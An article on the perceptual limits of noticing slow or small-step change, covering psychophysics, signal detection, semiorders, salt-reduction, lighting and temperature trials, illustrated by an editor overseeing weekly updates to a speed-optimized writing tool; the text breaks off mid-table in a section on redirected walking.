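# Perceptual limits on detecting gradual change

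## Thresholds, noise and the overseer's task

Perceptual limits on detecting gradual change restrict how well people notice changes that happen slowly or in small steps. Psychologists have studied them since the nineteenth century. They began with the smallest differences people can see, hear or feel, in a field they named psychophysics, and later studied people who miss changes in a scene or who monitor instruments for rare faults. The findings are relevant to any job in which a person approves, inspects or supervises something that changes over time.

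One such job belongs to an editor who approves weekly updates to a writing tool that proposes rewrites of clumsy sentences. Each week, engineers adjust the tool to produce rewrites faster. They measure its speed, but nobody measures the clarity of the rewrites. Suppose vaguer sentences take slightly less time to produce, so clarity declines a little with every update, although no engineer intends it. The editor reads a sample of the new output, compares it with what she remembers of earlier output, and approves the release or objects.

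The tool is an optimized system, meaning that people repeatedly adjust it to score better on a stated objective, here speed. Clarity is an unmeasured quality, meaning that people value it in the output but the objective and the metrics leave it out. Its decline is an example of drift, a change in one direction that is either slow or made of steps each too small for people to notice reliably. The editor is the system's overseer because she watches it and can correct it. Her reference is whatever she compares this week's output with, such as her memory of last week's output or a page she saved a year ago.

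### The just noticeable difference

The just noticeable difference is the smallest difference between two stimuli that a person detects at a set rate, often 75% correct in a two-way choice. Guessing alone gives 50% correct on average, so 75% is midway between chance and a perfect score. Dividing the just noticeable difference by the size of the starting stimulus gives the Weber fraction, named after the physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber, who observed that the just noticeable difference grows in proportion to the starting stimulus. For many senses, the fraction is roughly constant over the middle of the range.

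Pitch is a convenient example because frequency has a physical scale. A listener compares two pure tones, each of a single frequency. CCRMA's *Frequency Difference Limen Or Jnd*, a listening demonstration from Stanford, uses half-second tones around 1,000 Hz, separated by a quarter of a second. The higher tone comes first in only some pairs, and the frequency difference shrinks from 10 Hz to 1 Hz. In *Computer-based musical interval training program for Cochlear implant users*, listeners with no known hearing loss had an average threshold of 1.05% for tones of 250, 1,000 and 4,000 Hz. That is a Weber fraction of about 0.01, or about 10 Hz at 1,000 Hz. Users of cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve electrically, averaged 7.04%.

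These figures depend on the listener and the task. In *Frequency discrimination for pulsed versus modulated tones* (1978), the thresholds of 11 observers differed by a factor of up to 4 between methods and up to 27 between individuals. The context of a comparison can matter as much as the listener's hearing. *Pitch discrimination is better for synthetic timbre than natural musical instrument timbres* cites Weber fractions of 0.001 to 0.005 for musicians comparing two pure tones in succession, and 0.06 for musicians comparing pure tones within sequences of ten. At 1,000 Hz, these correspond to thresholds of 1 to 5 Hz and 60 Hz. The editor's work is more like the long sequence, because she reads the sentence that has lost some clarity along with many others.

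People can also detect a change without knowing its direction. Mathias (2010), in *Individual Differences in Pitch Perception*, identified listeners with otherwise normal hearing who were relatively insensitive to the direction of small pitch changes that they could detect. An editor might similarly notice that this week's prose reads differently without being able to tell that it reads worse. This is only an analogy. Clarity has no unit like the hertz, and a threshold for pitch doesn't provide one for clarity.

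### A point on a rising curve

The word "threshold" suggests a wall, with full detection on one side and blindness on the other. What experimenters measure is a curve, the psychometric function, which relates the size of a difference to the proportion of correct answers. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* gives its general form:

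ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x)

Here x is the stimulus level, which in a comparison task is the size of the difference. The guess rate γ is 0.5 in a two-way choice. The lapse rate λ covers the errors people make through slips of the finger or distraction, however large the difference is. F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The threshold is the value of x at which the curve crosses a level the experimenter picks. *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* sets that level at 75%, while several of the studies of musicians used about 70.7%, which gives a smaller just noticeable difference for the same listener.

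People can still detect changes below the threshold, but less reliably. According to *Effect of diotic versus dichotic presentation on the pitch perception*, a listener's sensitivity to a small change in the pitch of a complex tone doubles when the percentage difference doubles. Under that rule and the standard model of a two-way choice, a listener who is right 75% of the time at a difference of 1% would be right about 91% of the time at 2%, 63% at half a percent and 57% at a quarter of a percent. A step of half the just noticeable difference is therefore still detectable, but it takes roughly ninety comparisons to show with ordinary statistical confidence that 63% is better than guessing, and the editor makes one a week. These figures don't measure how far many such steps can move a system.

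### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

The editor must judge from a single release whether something has got worse, rather than choose between an old sentence and a new one. Her evidence is noisy, because a batch can read badly when the source texts were dull, or read well because she is well rested. Signal detection theory describes such decisions by treating the evidence on any occasion as a draw from one of two overlapping bell curves, one for noise alone and one for signal plus noise. The observer sets a criterion, the amount of evidence she requires before she reports a signal.

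Four outcomes follow. If clarity has dropped and the editor objects, she scores a hit; if it has dropped and she approves, a miss. Objecting to a harmless update is a false alarm, and approving one is a correct rejection. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in units of the noise's standard deviation. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, give the standard formulas for sensitivity and for the position of the criterion, c:

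d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

H is the hit rate and FA the false-alarm rate. The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes about 0.5, 31% about −0.5 and 16% about −1. A positive c means a lean towards "no". Two editors can then have the same eye for clarity and very different records:

| | Even-handed editor | Reluctant editor |
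|---|---|---|
| Hits | 69% | 50% |
| Misses | 31% | 50% |
| False alarms | 31% | 16% |
| Correct rejections | 69% | 84% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1 | 0 − (−1) = 1 |
| Criterion (c) | 0 | 0.5 |

The reluctant editor misses half of the harmful updates and her colleague misses 31%, but both are equally able to tell harmful updates from harmless ones. The reluctant editor requires more evidence before she objects, so she also raises about half as many false alarms. A manager who counted only the missed updates would wrongly conclude that she was worse at detecting harm. Schmidt (2015) argues in *Invisible Stimuli, Implicit Thresholds* that a hit rate is uninformative about detection without the false-alarm rate. Urging the reluctant editor to object more often would raise both her hits and her false alarms and leave her sensitivity (d′) unchanged.

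A d′ of 1 is close to the just noticeable difference. It produces about 76% correct answers in a two-way choice, and *Discrimination of Gain Increments in Speech-Shaped Noises* defines the just noticeable difference in sound level as the increment at which d′ reaches 1. Both editors are therefore working near threshold.

Older theories, such as high-threshold theory, would score the two editors differently. As Schmidt describes it, high-threshold theory assumes that an observer is either in a "detect" state, in which she makes no errors, or an "undetect" state, in which she can only guess. The hit rate must then be corrected for lucky guesses, and *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold* gives the corrected rate as 1 − (1 − H)/(1 − FA). Applied to the figures in the table, this formula implies that the even-handed editor truly detects 55% of the harmful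 updates and the reluctant editor 40%, so a difference in caution appears as a difference in the ability to detect harm. The same paper measured the faintest light that mice can see and found that thresholds based on d′ were independent of the animals' decision bias. That is a good reason to prefer d′ when judging an overseer, though calculating it requires updates whose true effect on clarity is known.

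Approval is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* considers the possibility that people report nothing there because they believe they would have seen the thing if it were present, rather than because they perceived a sign of its absence. For an editor at threshold, that belief is unreliable. If half of all updates harm clarity, an update still has a 31% chance of being harmful after the even-handed editor approves it, and a 37% chance after the reluctant editor does.

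### Three ways to miss a change

The editor may approve an update that reduces clarity for any of three reasons. The drop may be too small for her to sense, she may miss a larger drop because her attention is elsewhere, or she may sense it and not report it. The signed release form does not show which of these happened.

When the change is too small, d′ for that comparison is near zero, and neither a warning nor a bonus will help the overseer much. She needs a larger difference or many more judgments to pool.

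Inattention can hide things far above threshold, an effect psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, people count basketball passes in a film while a woman in a gorilla suit walks through the scene for five seconds, and about half of them report nothing unusual. The gorilla is an unexpected object, not a gradual change, but Rensink (2002) argues in *Change Detection* that seeing change needs focused attention too. An editor who is reading the sample for spelling and tone, or checking that the new version is faster, could miss a loss of clarity that she would spot at once if asked about it.

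Failures to report are harder to separate from failures to see, as experiments by Nartker and colleagues show. Participants judged which arm of a briefly flashed cross was longer. On the fourth trial a red line appeared off to one side, and afterwards 28.6% of participants said they had noticed nothing unusual. When these people were told about the line and asked which side it was on, 63.6% answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In a later experiment, the team showed some participants no extra object and asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. Only 7.2% of them said "yes", compared with 71% of those who were shown an extra object. These rates put c at 0.45, a bias towards "no" like the reluctant editor's.

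The team suggests that people may be cautious because they doubt that what they glimpsed counts as unusual, fear a follow-up question they cannot answer, or worry that noticing the line proves they neglected the cross. An editor has similar reasons for caution, and she also knows that an objection delays a release.

It is unclear how much the people who denied seeing the line had actually seen. Each participant supplied only one critical trial, because the line would no longer be a surprise on a second, so the researchers pooled the answers as if they came from a single "super subject". The pooled score of 63.6% is equally consistent with everyone having a weak impression of the line and with about 27% knowing which side it was on while the rest guessed. Nartker and colleagues tested one version of the second explanation by asking for confidence ratings. As a group, even the people who were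 confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance. This undermines the idea that every denial reflects total blindness to the line, but it does not show that any particular person who denied seeing it had seen it.

The same method would distinguish an overseer's reasons for failing to report a change. Someone could show the editor unlabelled old and new versions and ask which is clearer. Some pairs would be identical, to measure how often she reports a loss that is not there. If she chooses correctly in this test after approving the same updates at her desk, the changes were not too small for her to detect. A further round, in which she reviews releases as usual but is told to watch for clarity, would help separate inattention from reluctance, provided her false alarms are also recorded.

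### Seeing a change and inferring one

Rensink distinguishes between seeing that something is changing and seeing that it has changed. In the first case, dynamic change, the observer sees the transformation itself, as when a kitten runs under a table. In the second, completed change, she has no sense of the transformation, as when an object alters while something briefly hides it, and she has to compare a memory with what is now in view. Rensink separates both from difference, which is a lack of similarity between two things, whether or not one turned into the other.

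Observers detect sudden and gradual changes through different mechanisms. Rensink explains in his encyclopedia entry *Change Detection* (distinct from his review of the same title) that a sudden change produces motion signals that draw attention to the right place without effort. A transition that takes several seconds is too slow to trigger the motion detectors. The observer then has to find the change by loading information into memory, putting it into a coherent form, holding it across a gap, comparing it with the new stimulus, and moving on to the next item. If any of these steps fails, the observer misses the change.

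The editor never sees clarity decline, because nothing on her screen moves as one version replaces the other. Releases are a week apart, whereas the blank in a typical laboratory experiment lasts about a tenth of a second. She can only infer the decline by comparing the current version with an earlier one. If she works from memory, she needs to have stored last week how clear the sentences were, and she may have been thinking about something else at the time. With a saved page, she only has to spot a difference between two texts. She can also choose the size of that difference by choosing the page's age, since a page from last year is fifty-two updates old instead of one.

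## Small steps that add up to a large change

An editor can find a page from last year plainly clearer than this week's output even if she could never have told one week's version from the next. The same can happen with tones. Suppose a listener's just noticeable difference at 1,000 Hz is 10 Hz, and she compares tones of 1,000, 1,006 and 1,012 Hz. Each tone differs from the next by 6 Hz, which is below her threshold, but the lowest and highest differ by 12 Hz, which is above it.

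Matching in this sense is not transitive. A relation is transitive if, whenever it links A to B and B to C, it also links A to C. "Is as long as" is transitive, but "sounds the same as" seems not to be, because each comparison can hide a small difference and these differences add up. The editor might approve fifty-two updates because each reads as well as the one before, yet this week's output could still read worse than last year's.

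### Luce's semiorders

If indifference is transitive, a person who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, is also indifferent between A and C. Economists had reason to want this, because options then fall into classes of equal value, which economists draw as indifference curves. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, objected that people cannot discriminate between utilities as finely as this requires. His example is a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Someone prepares 401 cups, starting with one cube's weight of sugar and adding a hundredth of a cube from each cup to the next. The drinker cannot taste the difference between neighboring cups, so he is indifferent between each cup and the next. If indifference were transitive, he would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but he prefers the first.

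Luce replaced the usual ordering with a semiorder, in which a preference appears only when the difference in value exceeds a threshold. In numerical form, each option x has a value u(x), and the threshold is a constant δ:

x is preferable to y if u(x) > u(y) + δ

x and y are indifferent if u(x) and u(y) differ by δ or less

Weber's law fits this form if u is the logarithm of the stimulus, because a fixed percentage change in the stimulus is then a fixed change in u. Preference stays transitive even though indifference does not. If x beats y by more than δ and y beats z by more than δ, then x beats z by more than 2δ, so no fourth option can be within δ of both x and z. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* describes the standard model of choice as an idealization that sets the just noticeable difference to zero.

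### Whether neighbors really look the same

Luce's account concerns what people choose, but philosophers have argued over whether experience itself can have this structure. Their usual example is a phenomenal sorites series, such as a row of color patches that runs from red to orange although no patch looks different from its neighbors. The name comes from the ancient puzzle about a heap that seems to remain a heap however often someone removes a single grain.

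Speaks (2009), in *Intentionalism and phenomenal continua*, points out that if a long series of this kind is possible, so is one with three members. A viewer walks along the row from the red end and stops at the first patch that looks different from the starting patch. The patch just before it looks the same as both the starting patch and the patch where she stopped. Many people find the long row obviously possible, but it is much less obvious that three experiences could be related in this way.

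Fara (2001), in *Phenomenal Continua and the Sorites*, argues that indiscriminability is transitive. Her first premise is the truism that if two things look the same, then the way they look is the same. This makes looking the same a kind of identity, and identity is transitive. Her second is the truism that if two things look the same and one looks red, so does the other. Applied patch by patch along a row from red to orange, this would make the orange patch look red. Fara concludes that philosophers were wrong to think experience straightforwardly reveals failures of transitivity.

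Others kept the older view. Deutsch (2005), in *Intentionalism and intransitivity*, takes the color series at face value and infers that having the same felt quality is not transitive. The philosopher Crispin Wright had offered a proof of non-transitivity based on a change too gradual to notice from moment to moment, but Fara saw a tension between its assumptions. De Clercq and Horsten (2004), in *Perceptual Indiscriminability*, defend the proof by arguing that one assumption follows from the other, given a plausible physical premise.

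Another objection is that appearance depends on context. The middle patch may look one way beside a redder patch and slightly different beside a more orange one, so the two matches would involve two different appearances. Pagin (2012) replies in *A Note on the Phenomenal Sorites* that a modified form of non-transitivity still holds when context is taken into account.

The overseer's problem does not depend on who is right, because it concerns her performance and not what she experiences. The relation "cannot tell apart" is transitive if it means a d′ of exactly zero and sensitivities add along a series, since zeros add up to zero, but not if it means a score below 75%. In practice, a d′ of zero is hard to distinguish from a very small one. A person with a d′ of 0.05 would be right 51.4% of the time, and would need to make nearly 7,800 judgments to have an 80% chance of showing, in an ordinary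 statistical test, that she wasn't guessing.

### Twenty steps of 3%

Suppose clarity can be measured in units, and each update removes 3% of the clarity the writing tool still has. After twenty updates, about 54% of the original clarity remains (0.97^20). Suppose also that the d′ between neighboring versions is 0.3. The standard model gives the proportion of correct answers in a two-way comparison as Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. For neighboring versions, this is about 58%. The table shows the results for versions further apart.

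| Updates between the two versions | Clarity remaining | d′, if the steps add | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 0.3 | 58% |
| 3 | 91% | 0.9 | 74% |
| 5 | 86% | 1.5 | 86% |
| 10 | 74% | 3 | 98% |
| 20 | 54% | 6 | over 99.99% |

In the last row, the model predicts one error in about 90,000 comparisons, so nearly all of a real reader's mistakes would be careless slips. She would almost never confuse the first version with the last, even though she would do little better than guess when comparing each version with the next.

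The d′ column depends on additivity, the assumption that a reader's sensitivity to the difference between two versions equals the sum of their sensitivities to each update between them. This holds if every update moves the text in the same direction along one perceived dimension, the noise in the reader's impressions stays constant, and each 3% change is equally hard to detect. The doubling rule for pitch changes is consistent with additivity, though only over small differences.

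Additivity could easily fail for prose, because one update might muddle the pronouns and the next might drop a connective. If every update damaged a different aspect of clarity, and readers perceived these aspects independently, the combined d′ would be the square root of the sum of the squared d′ values. Twenty steps would then give a d′ of 0.3 × √20, or about 1.3, and a reader would pick the original as clearer 83% of the time. Updates that restored some clarity would cancel part of the earlier loss.

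### Salt in bread

Food manufacturers have tried to use this effect to cut salt for public health without losing customers, and many prefer to do it in small steps. *Detection of 12.5% and 25% Salt Reduction in Bread* (McMahon, Clarke and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial with 110 staff at an Australian hospital, which Girgis and colleagues published in 2003. The bread's sodium content fell by a quarter, from 780 mg to 585 mg per 100 g, in five weekly steps of 39 mg, or 5% of the starting amount. The staff's liking for the bread did not change significantly.

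Liking is an indirect measure of detection, since a person may notice that bread is less salty and enjoy it just as much. Bobowski, Rendahl and Vickers (2015), in *Preference for salt in a food may be alterable*, randomly assigned people to an abrupt or a gradual cut in the salt content of tomato juice over 16 weeks. Liking for the reduced-salt juice rose in both groups, so steady liking does not show that people failed to notice a change made in small steps.

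In a Dutch trial described in Medical Xpress' *Bread with 50% less salt is just as appetizing* (2011), 116 people chose their own breakfast from a buffet every weekday for four weeks, without knowing the purpose of the study. Two groups received bread with less salt each week, one of them with salt substitutes added, and a third group was the control. According to *Effect of Salt Reduction on Consumer Acceptance and Sensory Quality of Food*, a 50% cut did not reduce the amount of bread people ate. McMahon and colleagues add that the participants did not choose saltier fillings to compensate. But people may notice that their bread is blander and still eat it.

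In *A Successful Pilot Experiment of Salt Reduction in Tunisian Bread*, El Ati, Doggui and El Ati-Hellal (2021) asked customers directly about the saltiness of French bread from bakeries in the city of Bizerte. Each month, the bakeries cut the salt by 10% of the original amount. The 184 customers did not know about the cuts, and each tasted one sample. Of the 57 who tasted bread with 30% less salt, 79% called its saltiness normal, compared with only one of the 37 (3%) who tasted bread with 40% less.

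El Ati and colleagues conclude that customers did not detect cuts of up to 30%. None of the 184 tasted full-salt bread, however, so it is unclear how many would have called it normal. The collapse between 30% and 40% is also hard to explain if customers compared each loaf only with last month's. The last step removed 14% of the remaining salt, only slightly more than the 12.5% removed in the step before. Customers may have been judging against an older memory of how bread should taste, though different people tasted each level, which may account for some of the difference.

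*Effect of 25% Sodium Reduction on Sales of a Top-Selling Bread* reports a trial in remote Australian stores. Sales of the reduced-salt bread did not suffer. Complaints about quality came from 4 of the 15 stores that sold it, but also from 3 of the 11 control stores, whose bread had the usual amount of salt. Without the control stores, the complaints could have been mistaken for evidence that people noticed the reduction.

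McMahon and colleagues compared standard bread directly with reduced-salt bread, without intermediate steps. In their triangle tests, each taster received three pieces, two alike, and had to pick the odd one out, which a person guessing would do correctly a third of the time.

| Comparison with standard bread | Correct picks | Needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| White, 12.5% less salt | 26 of 62 | 28 |
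| White, 25% less salt | 19 of 62 | 28 |
| Wholemeal, 12.5% less salt | 25 of 72 | 32 |
| Wholemeal, 25% less salt | 25 of 72 | 32 |

None of these results is significant, but triangle tests are insensitive. A taster with a d′ of 1 would be right 76% of the time in a two-way comparison but only 42% of the time in a triangle test, so a panel of 62 such tasters would reach significance in about a third of experiments. The white bread tasters were also right 42% of the time, with 26 correct picks out of 62. Still, across all four results, tasters made 95 correct picks out of 268, or 35%, so most of them probably detected little or nothing.

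Tests on chilli con carne point the same way. In *Current salt reduction strategies and their effect on sensory acceptability*, panelists who compared ready-meals with the standard recipe did not detect cuts of up to 40%. These findings make salt weaker evidence for the power of small steps than it first appears. If tasters cannot pick out a large cut with the original beside it, dividing the cut into steps may hide nothing that a single step would have revealed. Other foods are less forgiving. A 15% cut lowered people's liking for multigrain bread but not for white bread in *Is a Consumer Perception of Salt Modification a Sensory or a Behavioural* *Phenomenon?*

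Bobowski and Vickers (2012) measured the steps themselves in *Determining sequential difference thresholds for sodium chloride reduction*. Ten trained tasters compared pairs of salt solutions, starting at about the saltiness of commercial soup and descending one difference threshold at a time to a level low enough for American low-sodium guidelines. This took 26 steps in plain water and 12 in a liquid with the more complex flavor of broth. *Sodium Reduction in Bouillon* gives the range of the broth series as 16.0 to 4.1 g of salt per liter, so twelve barely detectable steps, averaging about 11% each, removed nearly three-quarters of the salt. A manufacturer who wanted the reduction to go unnoticed would need steps smaller than a threshold.

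### Testing against a preserved original

A taste test shows that small steps hid a change only if tasters cannot tell neighboring versions apart but can tell the first from the last. Brookston Beer Bulletin's *Budweiser admits flavor drifted over the years* quotes a 2006 Wall Street Journal article about cans that the brewer, Anheuser-Busch, had frozen in 1982, 1988, 1993, 1998 and 2003. Beers brewed about five years apart could not be told apart by taste, but the 2003 beer was distinct from the 1982 beer and a little less bitter. The head brewmaster called the change "creep" and attributed it to endless small adjustments for ingredients, weather and consumer taste, while several former brewmasters said that the company had quietly made the beer less bitter. The quoted passages don't include the number of tasters or any blind-test scores, so this is the company's account and not an experiment.

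The frozen cans do illustrate the remedy, which is to test each version against a preserved original as well as its predecessor. The predecessor still helps the editor catch a sudden fault, and the original lets her catch drift because the difference from it grows with every update. In the twenty-step example, that difference comes close to the just noticeable difference after three updates, and after ten she would pick the original as clearer 98% of the time. Her memory of the original is a poor substitute for the saved page because it can change on its own.

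Her test should ask which of the two unlabelled pages is clearer, not whether they differ, because almost any two versions will differ in some way after a year of deliberate improvements. She could also save a second page that is only just clear enough to publish. In a semiorder, if the original and this second page are more than two thresholds apart, no version can be indistinguishable from both. A release that she cannot tell from the second page would then be noticeably worse than the original.

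A preserved original helps only if someone saved it before the decline began, so people would have to save examples of qualities that nobody yet suspects are at risk. The chilli tests also show that people can miss a large physical change, even when they compare it with the original, if they are not sensitive to that change.

### Pooling many weak judgments

Pooling many judgments can reveal a step that one reader misses. At a d′ of 0.3, about 220 independent paired judgments have an 80% chance of detecting a single 3% step, using a one-sided test that falsely flags 5% of harmless updates. Twenty-two readers could supply these judgments by comparing ten pairs of passages each. The judgments need to be close to independent, which they would not be if one reader judged the same passage 220 times and mostly repeated herself.

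Pooling judgments works much better when each one compares the current version with a preserved original. After three updates, fewer than thirty judgments give the same 80% chance of detecting the loss. After ten updates, five judgments are enough if all five favor the original, which would happen about 92% of the time.

The editor loses most of this advantage by comparing each release with the previous one. Suppose she makes one such comparison for each of the twenty updates and pools the results. To rule out guessing at the 5% level, she would have to prefer the older version at least 15 times. At 58% correct, she has only about a 10% chance of doing so, even though the tool has lost almost half its clarity by the last update. Running the full 220-judgment test on every update would catch far more, but it would also raise a false alarm, on average, for one in every twenty harmless releases.

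Someone also has to ask whether the sentences still make sense. The engineers could not learn this by pooling judgments about which version feels faster, even if they collected thousands.

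## How far a slow drift goes before people notice it

The writing tool changes only at its weekly releases. Evening light fades continuously, so an observer has no separate versions to compare. She might notice the change once the light has dimmed enough, or only if it dims fast enough.

People may notice a change once it reaches a certain size (an extent rule) or only when it happens fast enough (a rate rule). In a room lit at 1,000 lux (a measure of the light falling on a surface), a person who notices any fall of 20% will notice at 800 lux, whether the fall takes twenty seconds or twenty days. But a person who notices only changes faster than 1 lux per second could sit through a slower fall until the room was dark. Only an extent rule therefore limits how much an overseer can lose without noticing. The senses could also follow a mixture of the two, in which a slower change has to go further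 before anyone notices it.

### Dimming the lights

Building managers dim lights to save power when demand peaks, so researchers have had a practical reason to measure how far the lights can be dimmed. *The Effect of Ramps in Temperature and Electric Light Level* (Newsham, Donnelly and colleagues, 2006) reviews experiments in simulated offices. Kryszczuk and Boyce (2002), Shikakura and colleagues (2003) and Akashi and colleagues (2003) measured when people noticed a change. Tenner and colleagues (1997) and an earlier team that included Newsham (2002) recorded when people turned the lights back up.

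| Experiment | People | How the light changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kryszczuk and Boyce | 16 | Down, over 3.33 to 120 seconds | Noticed after a fall of about 20% |
| Shikakura and colleagues | 55 | Up or down, over 0 to 16 seconds | Unnoticed within about 8% at rest, and from −16% to +22% during office work |
| Akashi and colleagues | 24 | Down, over 10 seconds | Noticed after a fall of 15–20% |
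| Tenner and colleagues | 20 | Down by 8% every 3 minutes | Adjusted after average falls of about 30–60% |
| Newsham's 2002 team | 10 | Down by 1% of full output every 2 minutes | Adjusted after falls of 13–80% |

Kryszczuk and Boyce provide the best test of whether the rate of a change affects how far it goes before people notice it. Their participants watched a black target on a white background while the light dimmed at rates that differed by a factor of more than thirty, and the rate made no difference to the size of the fall they noticed. This supports an extent rule, in which people notice a change once it reaches a certain size, but only over short periods, because even at the slowest rate the light took only about 24 seconds to fall by 20%. At the fastest rate, it took about two-thirds of a second. If the recorded falls include people's reaction times, part of that 20% came after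 they had noticed, which could hide a real effect of rate.

Shikakura and colleagues also found no effect of rate. Akashi and colleagues used ten seconds for every dimming, so larger falls were also faster, and their experiment cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of rate.

The evidence is mixed on whether doing another task makes a gradual change in light harder to notice. Office work more than doubled the range of change that Shikakura's participants failed to notice, but mental subtraction made no difference in Kryszczuk and Boyce's experiment, and word puzzles made little difference in Akashi and colleagues' experiment. Participants in all three experiments knew that the light might change, which office workers and overseers often don't know.

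Chraibi, Creemers and colleagues (2019), in *Dimming strategies for open office lighting*, got a conflicting result with 17 participants. Elliott and Hu (2026), in *The detectability of vertical illuminance differences to optimize energy use*, summarize it as at least 80% of people not noticing a change that lasts longer than 4.86 seconds. Location may explain some of the conflict, because Kryszczuk and Boyce's participants looked straight at the target, whereas sensors in an open office may dim the lights over someone else's desk. When Elliott and Hu asked eighty people to pick out the dimmer section of a long wall, people did very poorly if that section was at the end. Speed also matters in videos. Observers in *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli* noticed under 1% of slow color changes and over half of quick ones.

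The large percentages in the last two experiments in the table are weaker evidence about detection than they seem, because a person who leaves a dimmer alone may have noticed the change and not minded. Tenner's participants let the light fall by about 30% when their lamps could reach 830 lux, 40% when they could reach 1,660 lux and 60% when they could reach 3,100 lux. If they had acted as soon as they noticed, Weber's law would predict similar percentages. More likely, people with brighter lamps had more light to spare. Newsham and colleagues suggest that larger falls may go undetected at rates of 1 lux per second or less, but the slow experiments they describe measured intervention, satisfaction or mood rather than detection.

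### When the eye adapts

Takemura, Ito and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive light*, tested slower dimming. They tried to match the pace of dark adaptation, the process by which eyes become more sensitive in dim light. Students sat by a dim lamp for 15 minutes and pressed one button whenever the light seemed to brighten and another whenever it seemed to darken.

When the lamp dimmed to 50% of its starting level over seven minutes, thirty students made 27 "darkened" reports during the fall, compared with 9 in the same period under constant light. When it dimmed to 54% over 15 minutes, forty students made 21 such reports, compared with 16 under constant light, and the difference was not significant in either the first seven minutes or the last eight. If detection depended only on how far the light fell, it would be hard to explain why two nearly equal falls had such different effects, though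 a sample of forty could have missed a small effect of the slower one. Adaptation also has limits. When the lamp dimmed to 20% over 15 minutes, thirty students made 28 "darkened" reports in the last eight minutes alone.

The constant-light sessions were controls, like the control stores in the Australian bread trial. The forty students still reported 36 brightenings during these sessions.

People eventually notice slow changes in light. When a featureless field of light fills their view, they detect a rise of roughly 74% or a fall of roughly 42%, and these thresholds are similar for slow and fast changes. At about 2.3% a minute, a change of that size takes 24 minutes, and people can tell that the light has changed even though they never see it changing.

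The direction of a drift also matters. Pastilha, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal dynamics of daylight perception*, seated 22 people in a white room and gradually made the light bluer or yellower. Half of the trials contained no change, so the team could correct for people's readiness to say "yes". When the light started out strongly bluish or yellowish, people needed a shift of 7.1 units of color difference to notice a drift toward neutral white, but only 4.0 units to notice a drift away from it. Every change lasted ten seconds, so larger changes were also faster, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of size and speed. The team suggests that people probably cannot detect typical color changes in daylight, but this extrapolates from ten-second changes to changes that take hours.

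### Warming a room

Hensen (1990) explains in *Literature Review on Thermal Comfort in Transient Conditions* that nerve endings in the skin respond both to temperature and to how fast it is changing. He describes experiments from the 1950s in which the slower the change, the further skin temperature had to move from neutral before people felt warm or cold. Kenshalo and colleagues (1968) found that the threshold stayed about the same at rates above 0.1°C per second, so rate matters mainly for slower changes. The boundary may differ between warming and cooling. In *Adaptation to warming but not cooling at slow rates of stimulus change*, Harding and Loescher (2005) tested rates from 0.3 to 1°C per second and found adaptation to slow warming but not to slow cooling.

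A rate of 0.1°C per second is 360°C per hour. Room temperature changes hundreds of times more slowly, so the skin experiments seem to imply that people won't notice it drifting.

In Griffiths and McIntyre (1974), 32 participants who did not expect the temperature to change rated their comfort every hour for six hours. According to Newsham and colleagues, they detected the change even at the slowest rate, 0.5°C per hour, at which a room takes three hours to warm by 1.5°C. They may have noticed because a person can feel too warm without remembering how the room felt earlier. Hensen explains that sensations of warmth and cold depend mainly on receptors in the skin, while discomfort reflects the general state of the body's temperature control.

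Wyon and colleagues (1971) measured how much temperature change people tolerate. They changed the temperature of a room by 0.5°C per minute, and eight participants could reverse the direction by signaling that they were too hot or too cold. The temperature swung across a median range of 9.2°C while participants did calculations and 5.6°C while they rested. Newsham and colleagues describe these swings as undetected, but a person can notice that a room has become warmer long before finding it too hot.

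The experiment has two other weaknesses. Participants always worked for two hours before resting for two, so the time already spent in the room may have contributed to the difference. The walls also warmed and cooled less than the air, so participants felt a smaller swing than the thermometer showed. Wyon's team also found that people tolerated wider swings when the temperature changed faster. They attributed this to skin temperature lagging behind air temperature, which gave people less time to feel the extremes.

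Newsham and colleagues conclude that office workers are unlikely to detect a rise of around 1.5°C over two to three hours. That is hard to reconcile with Griffiths and McIntyre, whose participants detected a temperature change that was about as slow or slower. Newsham's team then ran an experiment in which 31 people worked through an afternoon of gradually dimming light and a 1.5°C rise in temperature, while another 31 worked in steady conditions. Among people seated away from the windows, the first group became more distracted by temperature changes later in the afternoon while the second became less distracted, so at least some people in the first group had probably noticed the rise.

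### The frog in warming water

According to a popular story, a frog will sit in slowly heated water until it boils. In 1869, the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz put frogs in water and heated it from 17.5°C to 56°C in about ten minutes. A frog whose brain he had removed stayed in the water, but an intact frog tried to escape at about 25°C. Heinzmann reported in 1872 that an intact frog would also stay if the water warmed slowly enough. He heated the water from 21°C to 37.5°C over about 90 minutes, roughly a twentieth of Goltz's rate.

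Popular versions usually don't mention the missing brain or that these results conflict. In 2002, the zoologist Victor Hutchison called the legend incorrect because frogs in water that warms by about 1.1°C a minute become increasingly active and jump out if they can. That is about six times as fast as Heinzmann's heating, so it does not directly test his claim. Even repeating Heinzmann's result would not show that a frog had noticed nothing, because a motionless frog may have felt the heat but lost the ability to respond.

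### Walking in circles

Virtual reality gives a clearer example of how a small rate of change can add up to a large total. In redirected walking, a person wearing a headset explores a virtual world larger than the real room. The software turns the scene slightly as she walks, and she corrects her course without realizing it, so she follows a curve while believing she is walking straight. The software can also scale her turns and steps up or down by a multiplier called a gain, where a gain of 1 leaves the movement unchanged.

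To find the thresholds, researchers typically vary the gain and ask people whether the virtual movement was larger or smaller than the real one. *ARC* (2021) credits Steinicke and colleagues with the first comprehensive study but reports no general consensus on which thresholds to use. Published figures differ considerably:

| Source | Distance gain | Rotation gain | Smallest radius of the curve |
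|---|---|---|---|
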